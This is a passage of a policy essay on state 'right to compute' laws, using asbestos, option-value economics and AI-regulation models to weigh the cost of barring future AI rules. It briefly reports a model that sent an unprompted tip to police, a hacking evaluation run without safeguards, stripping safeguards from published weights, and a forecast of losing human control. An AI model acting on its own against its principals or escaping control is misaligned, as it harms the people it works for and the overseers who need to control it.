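Demand for asbestos grew in the meantime. Warships needed fireproofing in the First World War, and nobody considered the danger to shipyard workers at the time, according to OSHwiki, a European reference site on workplace safety. By 1934 Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, thought opportunities to prevent the disease had been "badly missed". Yet use in Western Europe and North America did not peak until the 1970s. Britain decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, and the European Union followed a year later.

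The hundred years from warning to ban somewhat overstate the delay, because Britain introduced rules on factory dust in 1931 and banned blue and brown asbestos in the 1980s. But asbestos was already in buildings all over the country. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, describes a surgeon who died at 47 of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under a London hospital had exposed him to the dust. His family received £1.15 million in compensation in May 2000, more than a century after Deane's warning.

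The European Environment Agency chose the asbestos case knowing that the inspector was right. Other inspectors must have raised alarms about substances that turned out to be harmless, and the agency had no reason to include them in a study of late lessons. The case therefore shows how slow proof can be, but not how often early warnings are right.

Asbestos is also a poor comparison for hacking, which researchers can test for in days, but a better one for harms that build up slowly in people. If talking to a chatbot every day from the age of eight made it harder to form friendships at 18, researchers would need about ten years to show it. By then the company would have replaced the chatbot many times, and could say that the study was about a product it no longer sold.

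Britain might still have been able to act in 1898 under a strict legal test. Deane's observations might have justified ventilation in factories, a narrow measure aimed at a visible problem, but probably not a ban.

### What a late restriction cannot reach

Late proof of harm is still useful if the legislature can then stop the harm. For AI, this depends partly on how the developer released the model. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it or add a filter within hours of an order. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy and try to remove the safeguards.

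A state could still forbid businesses from building the published model into their products and punish people within its borders for distributing copies. That would reduce casual use, but people who wanted the model for a crime would be the least likely to comply. Evidence is therefore most useful before publication, when a month's delay can matter more than years of delay afterwards. The Zero Energy results illustrate the risk. The institute ran the models without safeguards, so the results may be a better guide to what would happen if someone published equally capable weights than to what would happen with the version OpenAI sells.

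Data centres are easier to control because they can't be copied or quickly moved out of the state. A legislature can limit their noise or electricity use years after they open. Closing them is harder, since the owners may have spent billions of dollars relying on the old rules and the town may depend on the taxes. Legislatures often restrict new projects and let existing ones continue, as Arkansas largely did with its cryptocurrency mines.

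Users may depend on a system by the time its faults are clear. Suppose a rural hospital uses AI to read scans at night and no longer employs anyone for that work. Researchers then prove that the system misses a rare kind of bleeding in the brain. If the state bans it the next morning, nobody will read the night scans. The hospital needs time to hire radiologists, and some patients will suffer in the meantime whether the system stays on or not. If the researchers had found the fault before the hospital let its staff go, the same ban would have done very little harm.

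### Harms that appear quickly

Many AI harms are easier to detect and correct than the harms of asbestos. Millions of people may use a new model in its first week, so common faults soon come to light. The software can keep records, and a developer can often correct a fault without a recall. Anthropic's January break-in became public within about eight months, which is quick compared with industrial disease.

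Existing law also covers much of this harm, including fraud and injuries caused by carelessness. By October, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. On this view, states lose little by making AI-specific rules hard to pass. ALEC Action makes a similar argument for going after illegal conduct instead of the tool.

The argument works well when victims know they have been hurt, can tell what hurt them, and can find someone able to pay. It covers the neighbours of a noisy data centre, a business whose AI bookkeeper makes an expensive mistake, and a customer who loses money to a cloned voice, at least if the police can trace the caller. Montana's act leaves the general laws behind these claims in place, so a right to compute would do little damage in these cases.

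It works less well when the victim can't see the harm. The Philadelphia police didn't know that a model had written to them. If a computer rejects a woman's job application, she can't tell whether it also rejected hundreds of similar women, because the employer or the software company has the records. A law requiring them to disclose those records might be the only practical way to find out, but if the law applied only to AI, it might have to pass the strict test.

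Existing law is also hard to apply when nobody intended the act. Crimes such as hacking and making false reports usually require intent or knowledge, and nobody at Anthropic meant to send the police a tip. A negligence claim would need an injury, and a message in a spam folder is unlikely to count as one. There would be little basis for legal action until a similar mistake hurt somebody.

For the largest disasters, such as an attack that shut down hospital networks across the country, even immediate evidence would come too late, because patients would already have died. To prevent such an attack, a state with a right to compute would have to convince a judge that simulations like Zero Energy were proof enough.

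## What locking in a permission is meant to gain

Supporters of right-to-compute laws expect governments to restrict AI too early and too broadly, and want states to make that difficult in advance. Much of their published case comes from a few connected people. Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, wrote the State Policy Network guide to the idea. Barkley also wrote the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who defends Montana's act in a newsletter, is a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, according to Frazier and Cotton's *Scaling Laws* (2026). Because of these ties, their agreement is weak evidence, though their arguments may still be good.

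### Computing as speech and property

The liberty argument starts from rights people already have. People write, study and run businesses on computers, so a government that limits computing limits what they can say and do with their property. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of leading internet businesses, told New Hampshire legislators that free speech, innovation and property ownership now depend on people being free to use technology. Barkley calls the computer an amplifier of human thought, like the abacus before it, and says the new laws affirm an old right. The State Policy Network guide gives the example of a family that would need special approval to run a powerful AI system on a home server. Under the liberty argument, officials should have to justify stopping the family, because it has harmed nobody.

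Without such a law, officials may not have to justify much. *The Right to Compute*, an essay in Frazier's newsletter, argues that courts in the other 49 states would probably apply rational basis review to most AI laws. Under that test, a court can uphold a law for reasons the legislature didn't state. The essay fairly compares this to a boss who orders salespeople to write all their letters by hand, and a vice president who upholds the order by inventing reasons the boss never gave.

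Some AI laws would face a harder legal test even without a locked-in permission. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?* sets out an argument that the First Amendment already limits government caps on AI computation, because a cap would restrict the speech of people who use generative AI to make prose, images and music.

Companies are already using existing rights to challenge AI laws. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to stop the act, claiming that it compelled speech and interfered with trade between states. The Justice Department moved to join the case with an equal protection claim. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* says instead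 that the state's attorney general confirmed he would not enforce the law that summer. Either way, xAI got relief from the act without relying on a right to compute.

A right to compute therefore adds little for a novelist who uses a chatbot. It adds much more for a cryptocurrency mine or a program that balances a power grid, but these express very little, so the analogy with free speech is weakest there. Supporters can still appeal to property rights, but they need to explain why a warehouse of servers deserves more protection than a factory, whose owner has to follow the fire code even if the state has never proved in court that no milder code would work. The family with the home server is a better case, because the state would be intruding on private study. That case supports a narrower right covering individuals' own use of computers.

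Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*, says a right to compute makes innovators "innocent until proven guilty". But prosecutors can search a building and compel witnesses to testify before they have to prove guilt. A state that wants to restrict an AI model may need test records that only the developer has, and a law requiring the developer to hand them over might itself have to pass strict scrutiny. The presumption would be fairer if the state could get the evidence needed to challenge it.

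### The two laws supporters cite

The State Policy Network guide cites California's SB 1047 as a step towards requiring permission to use computers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to write safety plans, submit them to the state attorney general and be able to switch off models they controlled. Developers would not have needed the state's approval to train a model. Zvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* summarises most of the bill's requirements as having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

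Barkley and Chinault concede that the bill's computing thresholds were meant to catch only the largest developers. But they worry about the precedent, since a later legislature could lower a threshold until it covered a family with a home server. Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* reports that the bill also worried Steve Cobb, a former New Hampshire resident who suggested that state's failed constitutional amendment to its sponsor.

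Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly for nearly the opposite reason. He thought that covering only large, expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he said safety protocols "must be adopted" but any rules had to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained in a statement published by California Senate District 11 that the veto left AI companies facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". A year later Newsom signed a different law on frontier models. California needed only its ordinary procedures to stop a bill that its governor considered badly designed and then pass another.

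The Colorado AI Act is a better example for supporters, because it became law. It required companies to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, run risk management programmes and assess their systems' impact. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 despite "reservations", and legislators failed to rewrite it in two sessions in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). They agreed only to postpone it from February to June 2026.

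Colorado's legislators replaced the 2024 law before it took effect. A senator introduced the new bill on 1 May 2026, the Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026)). Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said the first "was pretty aggressive" (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)). The replacement drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. Companies must still tell people when an automated system plays a significant part in decisions about them, and people can ask for human review of an adverse decision. These duties begin on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays them (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

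Colorado's legislature was able to withdraw a restriction on AI without a locked-in permission. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many technology companies said the original act would lead firms to avoid the state. EPIC, a privacy group, considers the deleted duties important. The withdrawal doesn't show that the act was a mistake, because the act never took effect and nobody found out whether it would have driven companies away or reduced discrimination.

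The delay did burden companies, which spent two years preparing for rules that legislators kept trying to change. The State Policy Network guide says a right to compute would have given Coloradans a defence. But the later Colorado AI Act could have overridden a statute like Montana's, so Coloradans would have needed a constitutional right to be sure of a defence against their legislature.

### Mistaken restrictions last too

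The best argument for a lock is that mistaken restrictions can be as hard to remove as mistaken permissions. Dickinson and Frazier argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025) that statutes are "sticky" because businesses reorganise around them and some come to depend on them. Their example is a California rule on the flammability of furniture fabric, which became a national standard in practice and led manufacturers to put flame retardants that may be toxic into furniture across the country.

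A legislature with no AI rules can continue without them or regulate. If it passes a rule that later legislators can't remove, it loses the option of going back. A lock preserves that option by preventing the rule from passing. Evidence that narrowly passed referendum measures often survive for decades supports this argument, since it applies to restrictions as well as permissions.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes a restriction on computing that grew far beyond its original purpose. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to catch people who broke into sensitive computer systems. A 1996 amendment extended it to practically any machine connected to the internet. On a broad reading, its ban on exceeding "authorized access" then covered an employee who checked personal email at work against company policy. Lower courts disagreed for years about how far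 the ban went, until the Supreme Court rejected the broad reading in 2021, by six votes to three.

This is good evidence that vague restrictions can last and spread. But it counts against another of the supporters' arguments, that existing law already punishes bad conduct. Much of the existing law against hacking is this statute, which Congress wrote for a particular technology that was still new. If legislators in the 1980s had relied only on general law, prosecutors might have had to fit computer break-ins into laws on trespass and theft.

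Dickinson also gives a reason to expect regulators to be too cautious. The public blames the Food and Drug Administration when it approves a drug that kills people, but when it delays a drug that would have saved lives, few of the victims' families ever learn that the delay was responsible. A mistaken restriction on AI might likewise last longer than a mistaken permission, because people who would have benefited from a missing product can't organise to demand it. But developers know quite well what they lose from a restriction, and in Colorado they made sure legislators knew too. People harmed by a hidden fault in an AI system may be less aware of their losses than developers are of theirs.

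The symmetry argument shows that both kinds of mistake can last, but not which kind is more common. A lock blocks well-founded restrictions along with bad ones unless courts can tell them apart. Supporters say courts can do this by applying strict scrutiny, since a state that has identified a real danger and written a narrow rule should win. That is plausible for a danger with a long record. For a new danger, the state may have written the right rule but not yet have the evidence to defend it, and a judge would then block it for lack of evidence, as they would a bad rule.

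Expiry dates would deal with lasting mistakes more directly. Frazier has proposed that AI restrictions expire after a period such as two years unless legislators renew them. Dickinson and Frazier also propose a sunrise clause, which delays a law until officials can enforce it, and a compulsory review of whether the law worked. A five-year expiry date on the 1996 amendment would have required Congress to reconsider it in 2001, when most office workers already had computers.

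An expiry date doesn't prevent the harm a rule causes in its first two years. A start-up that closes because it can't afford an audit will not reopen when the audit requirement lapses. Legislators may also renew a bad rule without much thought. A lock is therefore better at preventing early harm, though an expiry date is more useful for ending harm that nobody foresaw.

Dickinson and Frazier doubt that legislators will use these devices, because voters reward visible action more than patient review. But a legislature willing to pass a right to compute has already agreed to restrain AI regulation. The same majority could make every state AI restriction expire after three years unless the law creating it says otherwise. Colorado legislators have shown some interest in reviewing old rules. On the day Polis signed the new AI law, he also signed one requiring state agencies to review their rules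 every five years.

### Whether firms would invest more

Supporters also promise investment. Barkley argues that a clear presumption in favour of computing reduces the "unknown unknowns" that drive investors away. The Reason Foundation testified that New Hampshire's bill "will drive future investment in this state", but neither it nor Barkley gives any figures.

In *Political uncertainty and investment*, Jens (2017) measured how companies react to political uncertainty more generally, using US elections for governor, whose dates don't depend on the economy. Companies' investment fell by 5 percent before elections, and by up to 15 percent in groups of firms especially exposed to political decisions. Close elections should create the most uncertainty, but they are also related to economic downturns. To separate the two effects, Jens used term limits, which force governors out whether the economy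 is weak or strong, to predict which elections would be close. A simpler analysis would have understated the effect of close elections by more than half.

The money may leave the state altogether. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, Falk and Shelton found that companies invested less in a state during uncertain elections and more in neighbouring states, and that investment in the first state did not significantly recover afterwards. A single state might therefore gain from locking in a permission, since Montana could attract a data centre that would otherwise have gone to Idaho. The case is weaker for the country as a whole, because much of Montana's gain could be Idaho's loss. If every state passed the same law, none would gain an advantage over the others.

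A right to compute would probably have a smaller effect than these studies suggest. An election for governor creates uncertainty about taxes, energy, wages and much else, while a right to compute would reduce uncertainty only about rules on computing. An AI company's largest costs may depend more on electricity prices than on those rules. Spending on research may also respond differently from spending on buildings, since research takes years and its technical risks may matter more to investors than the next election.

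A law that is easy to repeal may reassure nobody. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, examined investment in renewable power after states began requiring utilities to buy it. Companies that expect a policy to change may respond less to it, which makes the policy less effective. One sign that a state might change its policy was that it had already repealed an earlier electricity reform, as eight of 24 states had. An investor could see a similar sign in Arkansas, which changed a law protecting cryptocurrency mines 13 months after passing it.

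Montana's act also leaves companies unsure what it protects. CubCloud has to sue Missoula to find out whether the city's data centre rules are valid. Reason Foundation found a similar weakness in New Hampshire's bill, which would have let localities act against nuisances from data centres. The foundation warned that a town could approve a data centre, hold an election and then declare the building a nuisance.

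The uncertainty comes partly from the kind of rule these laws use. Dickinson explains that exact rules let people plan, while broad standards leave them guessing how a judge will decide. Most drivers would rather have a posted speed limit than a ban on driving unreasonably fast, which Montana itself tried from 1995 to 1998. Strict scrutiny is also a broad standard, so a company thinking of building in Montana knows that the state would have difficulty defending a licensing requirement, but not whether it would succeed. Some companies might prefer a modest reporting duty whose terms they can read in advance.

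Montana's act has been in force only since April 2025. Measuring its effect would require comparing planned investment in Montana and in similar states, before and after that date. Counting new proposals in Montana would not be enough, because the company behind the 5,000-acre project in Yellowstone County, for example, may have come for cheap land or electricity.

A constitutional amendment would be a stronger promise than a statute, but it may still not satisfy investors who expect a long political fight. The Stowers Institute halted its expansion in Missouri even after voters approved the stem cell amendment. For a single data centre, a permit with fixed terms might provide more certainty than a statutory or constitutional right. Reason Foundation suggested that New Hampshire towns consider nuisance objections before approving a project and not reopen them afterwards.

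### Panic, lobbying and delay

Supporters also hope that a lock would protect technology from public panic. Dickinson describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it and pass laws against it. The examples include the printing press, comic books and the elevator. These are mostly technologies that turned out well, and a list of harmful ones, such as asbestos, would support the opposite conclusion. Elevators also became safe while courts and regulators were imposing rules on them, so their record can't show that the rules were unnecessary.

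Strict scrutiny is a poor defence against laws made in panic, because laws can meet it most easily just after a disaster. Suppose an AI system shut down a hospital network and patients died. The next day, the state would have a compelling interest and far better evidence than the day before. A court might still strike down a rushed law that was too broad, such as a ban on every model that can write software. But a careful rule proposed a year earlier, which might have prevented the deaths, would have had less evidence behind it and been less likely to survive in court.

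Waiting is often sensible when a harm is small and fixable and the facts will soon be clearer. If a chatbot gives wrong advice about a tax deduction, its developer can correct it and the customers can amend their returns. By the next legislative session there may be nothing left to regulate. But waiting is itself harmful when the danger grows in the meantime or the damage is permanent. Newsom accepted this even as he vetoed SB 1047, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" (quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*).

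*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from industrial accidents, recommends rules that adapt as technology changes and officials with the technical expertise to write them. An agency that followed this advice would have to revise its rules often. In Montana, a company could challenge each revision under the Right to Compute Act, so the agency might put off loosening its rules as well as tightening them.

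Lobbying is a separate worry. Dickinson argues that large companies organise and end up shaping the rules meant for them, because each has much more at stake in a rule than any one voter does. They can also afford paperwork that would ruin a start-up. This is a serious objection to licences, which can keep newcomers out altogether, but it has less force against a duty that applies only to the largest developers. Big technology companies did not all welcome SB 1047, and Engadget reports that its critics included Meta's chief AI scientist.

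Companies can lobby for a lock as easily as for a licence. NetChoice, whose members are established businesses, praised New Hampshire's bill as a "hedge" against the unintended effects of regulation. If Dickinson is right about who wins lobbying contests, a well-organised industry could get a lock broader than the public would want and then defend it against repeal.

### Which gains need a lock

An ordinary statute that creates no special obstacle to later AI rules could deliver some of what supporters want:

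- Expiry dates and compulsory reviews can end restrictions that turn out to be mistaken.
- Exemptions for small developers can keep a rule from favouring the companies that are already established.
- A delayed start date can give legislators time to correct a law they passed in a hurry, if the danger allows it.
- Permits with fixed terms can reassure the owner of a particular data centre.

Other gains do require a lock, though not always one that binds the legislature:

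- A statute like Montana's can protect computing from city councils and state agencies while leaving the legislature free to override it.
- Only a constitutional right can force a later legislature to justify a ban on computing that existing rights don't cover.
- A constitutional right can also stop an overbroad law from taking effect when neither the governor nor the courts would otherwise block it.
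- Investors who need assurance for decades, beyond what a permit or contract can offer, would get the most from a constitutional right, but they would still have to consider the chance that voters will repeal it.

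## Estimating the option value lost

A lock brings gains, but legislators lose some of their ability to act on later evidence. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, first for wild land, then for factories and pollution, and recently for AI. Their work suggests how to estimate the value of what legislators lose.

### From a valley to a factory

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a government should develop land that nobody could later restore. Claude Henry published the same idea that year. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates the argument with two periods. The government can develop the land now and give up any later choice, or leave it and choose again in the second period, when it will know what each use is worth.

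Suppose a dam would be worth $6 million in the second period, and the untouched valley would be worth either $10 million or nothing, with equal chances. The valley is worth $5 million on average, so a government that compared averages would build. By waiting, the government could keep the valley if it proved valuable and build the dam if it didn't. The expected value would then be $8 million, the average of $10 million and $6 million. Waiting is worth $2 million more than building in the second period, so the government should build at once only if an early dam would earn more than $2 million in the first.

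In general, the option value is the expected value of choosing the better use once the government knows which it is, minus the expected value of the use that looks better on average today. It can't be negative, because the government can always ignore what it learns. It also doesn't depend on anyone disliking risk, so economists often call it quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older concept that does.

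Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. Suppose a factory costs $1,000 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year, and from next year the price will be either $150 or $50 permanently, with equal chances. At 10 percent interest, the factory's output is worth $1,100 today on average, so building now earns $100. If the owner waits a year, she can see the new price and build only if it has risen. She would then earn $650 half the time and nothing otherwise, which is worth about $295 today, so waiting is the better choice even though building now is profitable.

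Fisher treats the land and factory option values as equivalent. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* disputes this and divides the factory value into the value of new information and the value of postponement itself. Only the information part matters here, because a law barring future regulation prevents legislators from acting on new evidence.

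The OECD gives three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn. The information must also arrive in time to act on it. Under an entrenching law, researchers can keep learning about AI, but legislators can't use their findings until the reversal delay ends.

### Sunk costs and lasting damage

In the valley, doing nothing keeps both choices open, but with pollution or AI, both regulating and failing to regulate can have permanent effects. Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (working paper 1998, journal version 2000) explains that the permanent effects of regulating are a reason to wait, while those of failing to regulate are a reason to act sooner.

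Regulation imposes sunk costs. If a state makes a power company install equipment to clean its smoke and later drops the rule, the company can't get its money back. That is a reason to wait for better evidence. But pollution can do permanent damage, which is a reason to regulate before the evidence is complete. An AI developer that builds a laboratory for compulsory tests has a sunk cost like the power company's, while releasing a model that anyone can download is more like the permanent pollution, because it can't be undone.

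Pindyck models a government that can pay once, at any time, to end emissions for good. The harm from each unit of pollution rises and falls unpredictably. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis sets a level of harm at which the government should act, and Pindyck shows that uncertainty raises this level by a factor of γ/(γ − 1). The number γ depends on the discount rate and on the harm's expected trend and volatility. With a 4 percent discount rate, no expected trend and 20 percent volatility a year, γ is 2, so the harm would have to be twice as large as ordinary analysis requires before the government should act.

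This result supports waiting by a government that can still act later, though supporters of a lock could cite it as a reason to hold off regulating AI. The value of waiting in Pindyck's equations includes the option to adopt the policy later. A government that could never adopt it would lose that value altogether, and one that faced a six-year delay would lose part of it.

The cost of undoing a rule also matters. Pindyck describes earlier work by Charles Kolstad, who found that faster learning justifies lower initial emissions if the policy has no sunk cost. If some of the cost is sunk, the effect of uncertainty could go either way. A temporary reporting duty that costs little to set up is therefore easier to justify on early evidence than a rule that forces companies to rebuild their data centres.

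*Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) extends Pindyck's model to a government that doesn't know whether harm is trending up or down. The government observes the harm, updates its estimate, and should act once it is confident enough that the trend is upward. Strict scrutiny could replace the government's threshold with a judge's. If the state should act at 60 percent confidence but a judge requires 90, the state has to accept any damage that occurs while its confidence rises from 60 to 90 percent.

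### A formula for the cost of a lock

A legislature that wants a rough figure can use this formula:

**cost = p × u × D × (L + r × K)**

- **p** is the chance that evidence will show a restriction is needed.
- **u** is the chance that a legislature free of the lock would then act.
- **D** is the reversal delay in years.
- **L** is the loss per year that a restriction would avoid, after subtracting the restriction's own costs.
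- **r** is the yearly chance, during the delay, of an irreversible loss that the restriction would prevent.
- **K** is the size of that irreversible loss.

Multiplying p by u gives the chance that the lock delays a restriction that legislators would otherwise have passed. The rest of the formula gives the harm done during the delay.

The figures in this example are all invented. There is a 10 percent chance that evidence will show a restriction is needed, and a 50 percent chance that a legislature free to regulate would then act, so there is a 5 percent chance that the law blocks a needed restriction. That restriction would avoid $20 billion of losses a year. It would also remove a 2 percent yearly chance of an irreversible $1,000 billion loss, which avoids another $20 billion a year on average. If the law does block the restriction, each year of delay in reversing the law therefore causes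 $40 billion of expected harm. Because the chance of that is 5 percent, each year of delay has an expected cost of $2 billion.

Suppose the lock also brings a gain of $3 billion, such as extra investment or protection from a bad law. The table shows how likely the evidence would have to be for the cost to equal the gain. The delays of 1.5 and 5.5 years are the middle estimates for a statute and a constitutional amendment, drawn from the earlier repeal histories.

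| Reversal delay | Cost of the lock | Chance of evidence (p) at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $2 billion | 15% |
| 1.5 years | $3 billion | 10% |
| 5.5 years | $11 billion | 2.7% |
| 6 years | $12 billion | 2.5% |

With a one-year delay, the lock is worth having only if the chance of such evidence is 15 percent or less. A six-year delay lowers that limit to 2.5 percent.

The formula is accurate only when r × D is small. Over six years, a yearly risk of 2 percent compounds to 11.4 percent, which is close to the formula's 12 percent. With a yearly risk of 20 percent, the formula gives 120 percent, but the true figure is 74 percent.

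The formula also ignores discounting, so it overstates the cost of a lock if the evidence is a long way off. At a discount rate of 4 percent a year, a $12 billion loss ten years from now is worth about $8 billion today. Much of the gain from a lock might come sooner, since a developer could announce a data centre in the first year.

### Which inputs matter most

This table starts from the six-year delay, which costs $12 billion, and changes one input at a time. The ranges are also invented, but they are meant to be wide enough to cover real disagreement about each input.

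| Input | Low value | Cost | High value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of evidence (p) | 1% | $1.2 billion | 30% | $36 billion |
| Chance of action (u) | 10% | $2.4 billion | 90% | $21.6 billion |
| Reversal delay (D) | 1 year | $2 billion | 10 years | $20 billion |
| Yearly loss (L) | $2 billion | $6.6 billion | $100 billion | $36 billion |
| Yearly chance of irreversible loss (r) | 0.1% | $6.3 billion | 5% | $21 billion |
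| Size of irreversible loss (K) | $10 billion | $6.1 billion | $10,000 billion | $66 billion |

Doubling p, u or D doubles the cost. Doubling L, r or K raises it by half, because ordinary and irreversible losses each make up half of the yearly harm in this example. The cost therefore stays above $6 billion with a low value of L, r or K, but falls below the $3 billion gain with a low value of p, u or D.

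The size of the irreversible loss has the largest effect in the table because reasonable estimates of it can differ by a factor of a thousand. It is also the hardest input to check. The reversal delay is the most useful input for a legislator to study, because past repeals give some evidence about it and the law's drafters can change it.

Multiplying averages can mislead when the inputs move together. Evidence dramatic enough to make a free legislature act is also likely to speed up repeal, as the noise from cryptocurrency mines did in Arkansas. Suppose half of all dangers are obvious, a free legislature would act on 90 percent of them, and the lock would delay it by one year. The other half are hidden, a free legislature would act on only 10 percent of them, and the lock would delay it by 11 years. The averages are still 50 percent and six years, but the lock now costs $4 billion, a third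 of the earlier figure, because the long delays mostly affect restrictions that legislators wouldn't have passed anyway.

The delay also depends on the restriction. A court might uphold a narrow one despite the lock. If there is a 30 percent chance of that happening after a year of litigation, and lawmakers otherwise need six years to change the law, the average delay is 4.5 years and the cost is $9 billion. A statutory right adds almost no delay, and so almost no cost, to a rule that only the legislature would make. But if legislators wait for experts to agree because they expect a strict judge, D should include that wait too.

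### Slow adoption and unregulated firms

A legislature could also use economists' models of AI regulation. Most of these models assume a government that can change its policy as it learns, so they don't directly estimate the option value lost when a law bars such changes. They can still show what a government would lose if it couldn't respond.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it could not switch back. Society learns about the danger by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, however few sectors have adopted the technology.

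In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and the damage is between one and five times what a sector produces. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming is about 8 percent.

On these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster because its capacity for damage grows along with its usefulness. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the results depend on their assumptions. The direction of the result is more useful than the number of years, especially as their 20 percent figure is double a median survey estimate of existential risk from AI.

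Firms in the model adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. The government can slow them with a tax that differs by sector, or keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it looks safer. A government barred from doing either would have to accept the firms' pace.

A law barring regulation would do most of its damage before the disaster, by letting too many sectors adopt the technology. In the main version of the model, firms bear enough of the harm that they abandon the technology themselves after the disaster wherever they can, but half of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back. If firms bore little of the harm, they would keep using it even in sectors that could switch back, and the government couldn't stop them.

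### Learning by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay depends partly on the assumption that society can learn without using the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), a draft of an article published in 2025, instead assumes that wider use of AI in the first period makes the government more likely to discover any harm before the second period.

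A government has reason to adopt AI faster if it can withdraw it later. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of $1 billion in each of two periods. If AI turns out to be harmful, it also does $4 billion of damage in each period. The government values the second period at 90 percent of the first. If the government could learn nothing from adoption, it should adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below 25 percent. If it could learn from the first period and then withdraw AI, adoption would be worthwhile up to a chance of about 39 percent, because the damage would last only one period.

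If the government can't withdraw AI, it should adopt fully in the first period only when the chance of harm is below about 15 percent. Above that, it should start with partial adoption or none. Gans finds that an optimistic government becomes more cautious when adoption is irreversible, while a pessimistic one may still allow some use to learn more.

A legal bar on future regulation can move a government from the 39 percent case towards the 15 percent case, even if the technology itself is easy to switch off. A state could order a hospital to stop using a faulty AI system tomorrow, but not if it first had to amend its constitution. Gans's argument for rapid adoption therefore also supports keeping the power to withdraw the technology. A legislature that expected a right-to-compute measure to pass next year would have reason to regulate more strictly this year.

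### Speed limits that change with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to develop or deploy a technology that can't be scaled back. The company's incentives are worse than society's because it may not bear all of the harm or may capture an unusually large share of the gains. It also knows at least as much about the danger as the regulator does.

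The regulator works out the path it would choose if it ran the company itself with the information it has, then makes that path a cap. The company can go slower than the cap but not faster, and the regulator decides how far to raise the cap in each period as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit. They prove that no other policy does better in the worst case, over all the company's possible preferences and ways of learning.

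The intuition behind the proof is that when a company more willing to take risks than the regulator stops below the cap, the regulator would have wanted to stop there too. The company has probably learned something bad or wants to keep its options open. The regulator can therefore let the company decide when to stop and limit only how fast the company goes.

A regulator barred from acting couldn't keep the cap at its current level after bad news. A cap fixed in advance would either stop useful development that the evidence supported or allow dangerous development that it didn't support. Without a cap, the company would decide how fast to develop.

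This model also bears on Posner and Vermeule's argument that entrenchment makes promises credible. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only one of the policies with the best worst-case result that the regulator would still want to follow at every later stage, so the regulator doesn't have to bind itself or its successors. But a credible promise would be most valuable when a company has to build something expensive before it learns what the rules will be, and the company in the model doesn't have to. The model also assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society, which supporters of a lock doubt is true of real regulators.

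Koh and Sanguanmoo argue for being able to stop later, and don't think the time to slow down has necessarily arrived. They write that, with hindsight, a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments "seems premature", because more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught people a great deal.

### Promises made before the evidence

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) studies a regulator that has to commit to a rule in advance, without knowing how productive safety research will be. The regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling. It also wants to promise that no advance in AI will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake.

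In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, unregulated AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything in 18 months. The chance of an irreversible loss of human control over that period is put at 75 percent. Li Gan presents these numbers as judgements rather than estimates.

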